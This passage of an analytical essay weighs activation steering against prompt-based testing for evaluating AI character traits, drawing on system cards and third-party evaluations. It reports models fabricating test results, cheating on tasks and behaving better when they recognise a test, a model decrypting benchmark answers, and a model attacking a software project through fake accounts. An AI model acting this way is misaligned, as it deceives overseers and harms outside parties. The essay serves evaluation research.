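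More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, rely more on reading activations than on changing them. The tools in Anthropic's February 2026 card included sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a tool that turns an activation into a written description. In one coding session, the model reported that its new strategy had won in test runs it had never carried out, and the tool described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these readings, and the section on the model's internals reports no steering.

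The same card describes about 4,100 automated investigations in which Anthropic scored the model on character traits such as warmth, condescension, and an excessively discouraging or moralising tone. These tests measure traits without changing them. The closest equivalent to removing a trait is the "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without safeguards that Anthropic uses in some tests of dangerous capabilities. In an evaluation of automated influence campaigns, that copy scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from manipulation, though Anthropic judged the result inconclusive.

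OpenAI's published tests rely mostly on prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran automated red-teaming and tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. This method is a strong alternative to steering for predicting failures in use, because the prompts come from actual users. It can still miss rare failures, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

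Outside evaluators usually have less access. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used information from Anthropic and ten business days of API access to assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR could see the model's written reasoning, but an ordinary API, which takes prompts and returns answers, doesn't let a tester change activations. AISI's alignment tests place models in realistic simulated work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) varied how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. AISI also funds research on steering, including the work by Angell and colleagues.

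No public standard appears to require steering or ablation by name. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the rules it has to meet. It describes its compliance framework as a way to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that description doesn't commit it to any particular test of character.

### Models that recognise a test

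One argument for steering is that a model prompted to show a trait may comply only on the surface, as probably happened when Bas and Novak told a model to invent facts. But prompts worked about as well as steering for many other traits, so this is a good reason to add steering for some traits while still using prompts.

Evaluation awareness is a better reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in white-box readings, this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Not all models show this rise. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. But stated awareness may fall even if awareness itself doesn't.

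Awareness of being tested can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the models, in a line added to a task, that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one environment, but it suggests that good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

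Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Testers could use steering to estimate this by suppressing the awareness and comparing the results, which they can't do by reading activations alone. Steering might also help settle a dispute between AISI and Anthropic, reported in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When testers replayed an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and the two organisations disagree about whether better training or test awareness was responsible.

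It is hard to decide what to suppress. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar view of Gemini, which behaved less ethically when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a capability challenge. So suppressing a vector for "this is a test" may not change the model's belief about what the test is for, which may matter more. The model might also be able to notice an extreme push in itself.

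More realistic tests would avoid the need to alter the model. UK AISI found that models could no longer reliably tell its simulated working environment from real deployment data, but when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from harmless real tasks, so realism has solved only part of the problem. Evaluators also don't always need to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed its targets were simulated. Steering is most useful when a model behaves well in a test it recognises, because that behaviour is hard to interpret.

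### Access, false alarms and misuse

The most practical objection to making trait manipulation a standard method is that outsiders can steer only open models, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for Claude or GPT-6. Developers could run tests designed by outside evaluators, or let the evaluators run them on the developer's computers. Either would be slower than using an API, and in the first case the evaluators would have to trust the developer's account of what it did. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answers.

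Extreme settings are a separate problem, because better access doesn't make them realistic. Chia and colleagues argue that steering can reveal failures that would otherwise take months of conversation to appear. That would be a large advantage, but they didn't show that months of conversation lead to the same failures. It helps to test weaker pushes and to compare the steered answers with real harmful conversations. Without that comparison, a steered failure shows what a model can be made to do, but not how likely the failure is without steering.

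False alarms are likely because the test compares so many traits. Suppose a developer pushes ten traits and measures the other nine each time. That gives 90 possible cross-effects; suppose nine are real. If the test detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report about seven real cross-effects and four false ones. More than a third of the alarms would be false, even before counting mixed vectors or a biased judge. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but miss more real cross-effects.

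A developer can tolerate this false-alarm rate if an alarm leads only to a quick follow-up test. When steering suggests that warmth increases agreement with false claims, the developer can ask the model a few hundred questions with and without a warm system prompt. The same rate would be much harder to accept in a rule that blocks a release or ranks companies. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to choose steering vectors that produce fewer alarms, and they could often find them because steering vectors are non-identifiable.

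The risk of misuse depends on who has the weights. A vector that makes a model exploit lonely users could help someone build a harmful companion app, but only if they can change the model's activations. For a closed model, the main danger is theft or misuse by insiders. For an open model, keeping a test secret offers little protection because the general techniques are already public, though publishing a finished vector still saves an attacker work. Chia and colleagues released their code and data but share the altered models only case by case. Evaluators could likewise publish their scores and controls but withhold the vectors that cause serious harm.

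### Choosing a method for the question

| Method | Question it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Will users get this behaviour from the model as released? | Misses rare failures, and the model may recognise the test |
| Trait steering or ablation | What else changes when this internal direction is stronger, weaker or absent? | Results depend on the vector, and the setting may never occur in use |
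| Steering with reweighting | How often does this failure occur on these prompts? | Needs an accurate judge and realistic prompts |
| Fine-tuned test models | What will training for this trait do to the others? | Slow, and training can change much else |

Fine-tuning most closely matches how products change. When a developer plans to make its next model warmer, the most relevant experiment is to train a small copy to be warmer and measure its errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Steering is a quicker way to decide which errors to look for. Developers can also use fine-tuning to give a model known faults and check whether the usual tests find them, without the unnatural activations that strong steering causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with deliberately adversarial training as part of its argument that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

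Trait steering isn't ready to be a pass-or-fail requirement, because nobody has shown that it ranks models correctly or predicts failures in use. Developers still have good reason to use it to search for couplings, provided they confirm each one with ordinary prompts before acting on it. Estimating rare failures is closer to being a standard test, because it produces a probability that others can check by sampling directly, at least for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 samples. The next step for both methods would be to record predictions about a model shortly before its release and compare them with real conversations a few months later.
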